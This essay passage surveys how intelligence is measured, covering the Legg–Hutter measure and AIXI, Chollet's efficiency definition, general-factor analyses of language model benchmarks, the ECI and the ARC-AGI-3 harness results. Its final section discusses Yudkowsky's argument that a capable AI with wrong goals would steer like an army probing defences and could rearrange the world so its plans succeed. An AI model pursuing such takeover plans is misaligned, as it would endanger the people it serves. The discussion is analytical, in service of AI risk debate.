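Legg and Hutter describe a series of agents with rising scores, starting with one that acts at random. The next agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, and nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record. This agent scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

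The table learner still misses simple patterns. Suppose the agent has two buttons, sees nothing, and earns a reward only when it presses a different button from last time. The table doesn't record which button came before, so the agent never learns to alternate, whereas an agent that remembers two steps back does.

Other environments require foresight. In one, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there always gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down after a climb gives a large one. Over the first two rounds, resting twice gives a total reward of 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward prefers to rest.

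The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. Before each action, AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits AIXI's experience so far. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K*. Finding the shortest program that prints something requires knowing what all the shorter programs eventually print, but some of them run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

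No universal machine can therefore compute AIXI, but this puts no practical limit on how well a computer could score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. An agent can store AIXI's first *k* decisions in a table, with *k* large enough that later rewards hardly matter. The table would be enormous, but Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient. They note that people wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

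The formula therefore compares strategies and disregards the hardware that carries them out, including its speed, which mattered a great deal in chess. The environment waits for the agent's move, so thinking time doesn't affect the score. A beginner who followed Stockfish's instructions with a pencil would score exactly as well as Stockfish, and a mind a million times faster than ours would score no higher unless it also made better choices.

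### How the language of description changes the ranking

The score also depends on the reference machine, which supplies the language for describing environments. In a toy case with only three environments, agent A does very well in the first and badly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the first and very good in the other two. The shortest descriptions of the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long in one language, and 1, 3 and 4 bits long in another.

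| | A's reward | B's reward | Weight, first language | Weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Environment 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| **A's score** | | | 0.525 | 0.4875 |
| **B's score** | | | 0.5875 | 0.419 |

B is more intelligent in the first language, and A is more intelligent in the second. A scores 0.4 higher than B in the first environment and 0.7 lower in each of the other two, so A leads overall whenever those two together weigh less than 4/7 as much as the first. Adding one bit to the length of the shortest program for each of those two is enough to put A ahead.

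The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for intelligence, though for many other purposes it hardly matters. Switching machines changes *K* by no more than the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. A fifty-bit change makes little difference to a string whose shortest description takes a million bits. In the formula, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so fifty bits can change that weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

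Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. For any computable agent, such as one that always does nothing, they design a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves like the usual mixture of all the others. After any other action, it gives no reward ever again. An AIXI designed for this machine also does nothing, provided that doing nothing has even a small expected reward. Doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can on this machine, but the same AIXI can get close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary one.

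AIXI never learns from experience that the threat is empty, because it would have to disobey to find out. In a game of guessing bits, it could go on getting a third of them right when tossing a coin would get half. A system that only predicts avoids this trap because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. Changing its reference machine causes only a limited number of additional mistakes.

Leike and Hutter call their reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. We could require a machine to be easy to describe on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation does not converge. Even a rule that excluded the unnatural machines would probably still allow reversals as mild as the one between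 A and B.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If one agent does better than another somewhere, there is always an environment that rewards the second and punishes the first. Such dominance would have made a comparison between two agents hold in any language.

### No Free Lunch, and the exchange of 2017

An older result seems to go further and make all agents equal. The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, state that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. For example, suppose a program sees two coin tosses and has to guess the third, and all eight sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third toss is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so either guess is right once and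 wrong once. The same is true after the other three possible pairs of tosses, so every program, however clever, gets four out of eight right.

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to argue that no intelligence is general. Humans and octopuses are each specialised in being what they are, he wrote, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He concluded that if intelligence depends so closely on a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, improving the brain alone can't increase it indefinitely, so Good's intelligence explosion can't happen.

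Yudkowsky answered that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepted the theorem but denied that it describes our world. If all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, a thousand heads in a row say nothing about the next toss, and nobody can learn anything from experience. In the actual world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will very probably do so again. Among methods that try to exploit such regularities, some are more general than others:

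1. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others.
2. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at 50 per cent and adapts to a coin with any fixed bias.
3. A person can also spot the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule only settles on one head in three.
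4. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, eventually learns any pattern that a short program can produce, but no computer can run it.

The more general methods lose little when the coin turns out to be fair. Yudkowsky concludes that one agent can be better than another at nearly everything that occurs in our world, even if it isn't better in every conceivable world. Humans aren't fully general, but unlike octopuses, they have managed to work on the Moon, where induction from past experience still works.

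Yudkowsky is clearly right about the theorem. Legg and Hutter gave the same answer ten years earlier, pointing out that their formula doesn't weight environments equally. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility also support this answer, since they are the kind of regularity a better learner could exploit. But Yudkowsky calls his ordering informal, and his examples are easy to rank because each method can handle more or less everything the one before it could. Two agents may be general in different ways, as A and B are, and then the regularity of the world isn't enough to determine which is more general.

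Chollet also argued empirically that if brains alone determined what people could achieve, those with exceptional IQs would have taken over the world. MIRI replies that all human brains are very similar, so the differences among people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. The program AlphaGo Zero reinvented Go and beat the best players after three days of playing against itself, which no human could have done alone.

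Go is a favourable example, however, because a computer can play millions of games very cheaply, without the waiting that slows work such as drug trials. Yudkowsky concedes that every learner needs some experience, but replies that this doesn't show it needs a great deal, or thirty years rather than three days. That is true, but neither he nor Chollet could say how much experience the important problems require.

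### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet gave a fuller account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). By then he acknowledged that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, and that in our universe they are not. He still rejected Legg and Hutter's single scale and proposed to measure something else.

Chollet objects to measures of performance because a system can gain skill without intelligence. Programmers can build in the solution, as they did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and always copies the move from the stored situation most like the present one. With enough examples, such a program could play any video game well, but it could not cope with anything far from its examples.

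Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, its experience, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter would count a gigantic table of answers as intelligent as long as it works, while Chollet would attribute the intelligence to whoever compiled the table.

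This definition requires specifying a range of tasks, and he thinks that only human tasks make a sensible choice at present. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so you could calculate a general fitness score, but the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

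Despite these disagreements, *On the Measure of Intelligence* allows for superhuman intelligence. Chollet sees no reason to assume that humans are as efficient as a learner can be, and he grants that people may build systems that generalise better than we do or over a wider range of tasks. He therefore does not challenge Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and he gives up much of what the argument in the 2017 essay relied on, though he could still argue that progress will be gradual.

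Chollet's ARC tests apply this definition with unfamiliar visual puzzles that most people find easy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle, while definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them.

### Measures since then

No one can calculate an agent's Legg–Hutter score exactly, but one can estimate it by generating random environments and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that it is not straightforward. In an older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, the test-taker supplies missing letters in sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between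 two simpler sequences, has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Because *K* is uncomputable, the C-test uses a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a version for superhuman systems, with language models as the point of reference.

Recent papers disagree about what a universal measure should count. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the Legg–Hutter score as a continuum from artificial general intelligence through superintelligence to AIXI, and treats exact boundaries between these stages as unnecessary. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because the regularity of the world justifies giving simple environments more weight, but not halving the weight with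 each additional bit or counting the bits in one particular language.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats the Legg–Hutter measure as a special case of a broader ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares several candidate definitions, including learning efficiency, and notes that teachers tend to call fast learners gifted rather than students who are "walking encyclopedias".

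*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes comparing brains and machines by more than one number. One quantity is the useful structure a system gains while learning, divided by the energy it dissipates, which can be reported in bits per joule. A fully trained program that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, however capable it is, so the paper records the system's existing knowledge and its behavior as separate quantities.

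A single scale of intelligence is therefore possible, but there are many such scales, and they can rank the same two agents differently. Mathematics doesn't determine which scale to use.

Having many scales to choose from doesn't restore the equality that Wolfram's argument depends on. In the game with two buttons, a program that alternates collects every available reward, while one that keeps pressing the same button collects nothing. These two programs, the random agent, the table learner and its successors all run on the same universal computer, but their scores generally differ under natural reference machines.

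Leike and Hutter found reference machines on which all agents score the same, if the agents live for a fixed number of rounds. On such a machine, every environment comes with a string of random bits that reverses some of the agent's actions before they take effect. The agents score the same only because, averaged over all possible strings, their actions don't affect their expected rewards.

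## Language models: one score or many abilities?

The choice among scales of intelligence matters less when those who do better at one task also do better at most others. Almost any weighting of the tasks then produces the same ranking, and a single score leaves little out. Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago. Researchers have since looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

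### What people's test scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the debate that followed.

Suppose many people take three tests, and their scores correlate as follows, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none at all:

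| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | |
| Memory | 0.63 | 0.56 |

In Spearman's model, a person's score on each test is *g* times a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If these specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for memory reproduce the table exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. One can also calculate the loadings from the table. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9.

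A test's squared loading is the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. Here it is 81 per cent for vocabulary, 64 per cent for arithmetic and 49 per cent for memory, an average of 65 per cent.

This perfect fit is easy to get, because one can often find three loadings that match three correlations. A fourth test makes a fit harder, because four loadings must then reproduce six correlations. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, it must correlate at 0.54 with vocabulary, 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with memory. If it is a second memory test and its correlations are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, no single factor fits.

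Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that general intelligence exists. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise from many small, unrelated elements, often called bonds, if each test draws on a large sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, and vocabulary uses 81 of them at random, arithmetic 64 and memory 49. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 52 bonds. If each score is the sum of the bonds it uses, their correlation is 52/√(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, so the table is the same as before, although nobody in this example has any general ability.

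Another explanation is that abilities reinforce each other as people grow up. A child who reads well picks up more words and finds written arithmetic problems easier to follow, so abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause, and Thomson could accept only the first. The summary is consistent across different sets of tests, which produce versions of *g* that correlate at more than 0.95, and it predicts performance at school and at work.

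### Why nobody is twice as intelligent

IQ is a common score of this kind. Testers traditionally rank people by their results, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that both numbers are conventions. If testers chose 0 and 1 instead, IQs of 115 and 130 would become scores of 1 and 2. The person with the higher score would be 13 per cent more intelligent on the usual scale and twice as intelligent on the new one, so neither comparison is meaningful.

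Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, since 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree. Physicists solved it with the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, but nobody has found an equivalent zero point for intelligence. The distances between IQ scores are also partly conventional, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because testers fit the results to a bell curve.

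The score can still rank people, but "a thousand times as intelligent as a human" has no meaning on this scale. One can say instead that a machine solves a thousand times as many problems in an hour, which describes its performance on those problems.

### The same analysis for models

Researchers look for a common factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method) as a test. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, so the three factors overlapped a good deal.

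*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers a much larger sample of 591 models, selected from 3,862 on the website Hugging Face mainly by removing near-copies. The models took 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. In people the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

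Part of that difference comes from the tests. Benchmarks are often very long, which makes their scores more reliable, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The 12 tests also left out spatial ability, so they were more alike than the tests in a good test battery for humans.

One dominant factor also appears in recent studies, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Krakauer's paper. The research institute Epoch AI reports a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

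| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | 65 | 163 | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

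In people, a general factor typically captures 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods. Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, including some that is specific to single tests. For the three invented tests above, it captures 76 per cent of the variation, although *g* accounts for only 65. A small set of similar benchmarks will also produce a higher figure than a large and varied one.

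*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that the common factor explains nearly all the differences between models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but much less of them on a mathematics test and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Still, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

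Most of these samples mix old and new models, which is a serious problem. If you tested children aged five to fifteen, their reading, arithmetic and shoe sizes would all correlate, because all three increase with age. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so mixing them would also make scores on different tests correlate.

Krakauer dealt with this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model fell above or below the line. These differences still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component captured 77 per cent of their variation. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date therefore tends to be unusually good at other things too.

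Krakauer also claims that the general factor has been weakening, but there is less evidence for this. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven models from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies taking different approaches, but seven models per period is a very small sample. He concedes that he can't confirm a second factor.

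Krakauer also reports that when he subtracts the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that models improve at one thing at the expense of another. The method produces much of this result. Since the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. Treating five columns of random numbers the same way would give an average correlation of about −0.25. It may be more informative to look at which leftover scores tend to rise together. Competition mathematics goes with hard science questions, and school arithmetic goes with writing code.

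### How Epoch AI computes a single score

The most widely used common score for models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula works like the one for Elo ratings, with the benchmark as the opponent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

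Two equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes. WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, α(*C* − *D*) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59 per cent. On ARC-AGI it is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, which gives 72 per cent. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI.

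Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from a table of benchmark scores with many gaps. A program finds combinations of values that would make those scores plausible, and each model's ECI is its average capability across those combinations. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on benchmarks that link theirs. This allows comparisons between a new model and one from years ago, when most of today's benchmarks didn't exist.

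Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists the model's score as 167.

The ECI has no true zero, and on an earlier version of the scale GPT-5 scored 2.7, so we can't conclude from the scores that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. A difference between two scores has meaning only for a particular benchmark. If we treat an expected score of 80 per cent as odds of 4 to 1, the 41.2 points between GPT-4 and Astra multiply the odds by about 27 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by about 5,700 on one with ARC-AGI's slope.

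The essay on the missing y-axis raises the deeper objection that the distances between models depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Real benchmarks fit that curve only roughly. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so an apparent speed-up in AI could partly reflect a change in the benchmarks. On the ECI, as on IQ tests, the order of scores is therefore fairly well defined, but the distances between them are not.

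### One ability, or many trained at once

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one factor captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores would still rise together in that world, because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay to improve all the abilities at once.

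Spearman and Thomson had much the same disagreement about people, but experiments are easier on models. Companies can change a model's size and training data, and see which abilities change.

Among Ilić and Gignac's models, larger ones tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation between the factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was 0.54, which corresponds to about 29 per cent of the variation (0.54 squared). The gains were steepest up to about ten billion parameters and smaller after that. A larger network could have more of one general ability or more of Thomson's small bonds, so the correlation does not settle which explanation is right. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, which would make their abilities rise together even if they had little else in common.

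Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component, which it named "Claudiness" and which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this evidently did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers the large sums companies spend on specialised training data better evidence, although that training may also improve other abilities.

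A good test would be whether the general factor predicts models' scores on an unusual task that none of them has trained on. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains. Tasks that models fail also attract more attention than tasks they pass, which biases the choice of task.

The answer affects how a superintelligence might arise, though not whether one could exist. In the deep world, a system far better than people at mathematics and programming would probably also be far better at most other intellectual work. In the contingent world, it would be far better only at the kinds of work its makers had paid to train it on. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents training models on everything, but expects general progress to continue only as long as investment does.

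### ARC-AGI-3 and the rules of the test

A model with a high common score can still be surprisingly weak at some tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored very low on a set of simple puzzle games.

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest of Chollet's ARC tests, which measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each game is a small turn-based world without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

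In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for Astra. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Switching to the Provider Adapter made far more difference than changing the amount of reasoning. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

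TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Under the standard rules, the leading model still falls well short of full marks on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve all of it. It isn't obvious that these are the right rules. Krakauer compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down. ARC Prize uses a shared harness so that it can compare companies fairly, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

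With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize regards this as a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

This unevenness makes it hard to put people and models on one scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Suppose people find a puzzle game easy and a difficult algebra problem nearly impossible, while models find the reverse. A formula that gives each task a single difficulty can't fit both groups. The paper proposes giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

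This also weakens the third step of Wolfram's argument, which treats intelligence as roughly equal wherever it occurs. A common factor describes differences within a group that took the same tests. It can support a ranking of language models, but a person, a slime mould and a storm have never all been scored on the same tests, so the factor gives no reason to call them equal.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

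The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so ranking it is a mistake and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any of us. Kelly expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

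Kelly's main reason is that engineers always face trade-offs. A machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as one built for it, just as no single machine today outdoes an average person at every physical task. Kelly also accepts that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", but unlike Wolfram he gives this little weight, because time matters for real computers. Like Wolfram, though, he doubts superhuman AI.

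A similar dispute broke out in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports, LeCun denied that general intelligence exists, in humans or anything else. He thinks people are specialised and only seem general to themselves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are extremely general.

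The distinction between universal and general intelligence is a good one. A universal intelligence would be good at every conceivable task, and the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a learner that beats the others on average over all of them. A general intelligence only needs to learn a wide range of things. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports the similar objection that people may not be the best at every task but are clearly generalists compared with a calculator. LeCun is still right that people tend to judge what counts as a wide range by human standards.

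Neither answer rules out superintelligence. LeCun later proposed replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. So a person can deny that general intelligence exists and still expect machines to surpass people.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers Kelly with an example from baseball. The job of a centre fielder has several dimensions: running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's writer, because he is better at each of them. Similarly, "smarter" has a clear meaning for an entity that leads in every dimension of intelligence, even without a common factor.

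The chance that one agent leads in every ability depends on how the abilities are related. Suppose two agents are equally good overall, and each is equally likely to be better at any one of ten unrelated abilities. The chance that one of them leads in all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. For agents like these, Kelly is right that neither is simply smarter. Leading in all ten is much more likely if the abilities share a common factor, as they do in language models, or if one agent is far ahead in general.

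Bostrom's definition requires a machine to outperform people in "virtually all domains", so it can still lose in a few. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of beating people at each of 100 unrelated tasks. It has only about a 37 per cent chance of winning at all 100, but on average it will win at 99, which is enough to meet the definition.

Kelly's trade-offs don't prevent this either, because people face trade-offs too. A superintelligence could also use specialised programs as tools, as a person uses a calculator.

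A commenter on the Princeton post makes a better objection, which is that we know the skills of a centre fielder much better than the components of intelligence. So nobody can show that a machine leads in every dimension, only that it leads on every task someone has thought to test. The post expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. Whether they had done so on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 depended on which harness one considers fair.

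## The Wolfram–Yudkowsky conversation: what the argument means for the danger of AI

An AI might not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that AI much more capable than people will probably kill everyone. In November 2024 he discussed this with Stephen Wolfram for more than four hours on *Machine Learning Street Talk* (MLST), a podcast about AI.

According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky's main concern was alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people actually want. He thinks advanced AIs may develop goals of their own that conflict with human values. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. MIRI (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's objection to the phrase "AI risk", which is that nobody would call an asteroid on course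 for Earth "asteroid risk".

### Computing and steering

In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), Wolfram says that he has long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter than he is too. This is in slight tension with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which he and the universe should be equals. Perhaps he meant that the universe does far more computing than he does. In that sense, people have always lived among greater intelligences, so living with a superintelligent AI would not be new.

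Yudkowsky is worried about steering, which means bringing about a particular outcome despite obstacles. Even if a storm computes as much as Wolfram says, it doesn't steer. An invading army will search a town's sea wall for its lowest point or wait until the guards are asleep, but a storm will do neither. The town can therefore protect itself against storms by studying past ones and building high enough. Past attacks are a much poorer guide to defending against an army, because the army also studies the wall. Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI with the wrong goal would be like the army, and better at planning than the town.

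Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility, which limits planning. No AI could foresee every consequence of a plan to take over the world, just as no AI could work out the weather a year ahead. But a planner rarely needs to foresee everything. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner, even though predicting its moves requires running something like Stockfish. In Wolfram's terms, the predictable result is a pocket of reducibility.

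Planners can also correct their mistakes as they go. Suppose a ship's position error starts at one metre and doubles every hour. After ten hours without corrections, the ship is 1,024 metres off course. If the crew brings the error back to one metre every hour, the error never exceeds two metres, even though the crew can't predict the distant future any better. This only works if the planner can observe its errors and has time to fix them, so irreducibility does make plans with a single irreversible step riskier, for an AI as well as for people.

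In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that scientists can't confine themselves to reducible questions, because studying nature often raises irreducible ones. A planner has more choice, since it can look for another route to its goal if one depends on an unpredictable process. In his 2023 essay on AI, Wolfram observes that people have made their world more predictable largely by building and controlling the environment they live in. An AI could do the same, and one that rearranged the world to make its plans work would be close to what Yudkowsky fears.

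### Who decides what a goal is

Nearly two hours into the conversation, Wolfram and Yudkowsky turned to the difference between mechanistic and teleological explanations. A mechanistic explanation of a thermostat might be that a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. A teleological one would be that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. Both can be correct, which raises the question of whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or only to the person describing it.

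Wolfram tends towards the second answer. In 2023 he wrote that a computational system, once set in motion, just follows its rules, and that its direction has to come from "outside the system". He argues that people get their goals from their biological and cultural history, and that an AI running on a computer has to get its goals from people, at least as far as people can recognise them as goals. He expects a future civilisation of AIs to have its own history, but thinks describing its activity in terms of human purposes will be as anthropomorphic as describing nature that way.

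Yudkowsky's argument still holds if this answer is accepted. People can leave open what an AI "really" wants, treat it as a box that tends to push the world towards certain outcomes, and ask whether people would survive those outcomes. They can also apply the test that the barium experiments applied to flatworms, which is whether the system finds another route when its usual one is blocked. If it does, people have reason to be careful about what it is heading for, whether or not they say it "wants" to get there.

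A digression about physics led to the same difficulty. Wolfram argued that an AI might perceive the physical world in a valid way that is alien to us, since even thinking a million times faster could undermine our idea of space. He may be right, but he agreed that the AI would still appear to us to obey our physics, and people can ask in their own terms whether it is going to kill them. Late in the conversation, Yudkowsky compared himself to someone reporting a forest fire and complained that Wolfram wanted to define fire first.

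### From a stray goal to a lethal one

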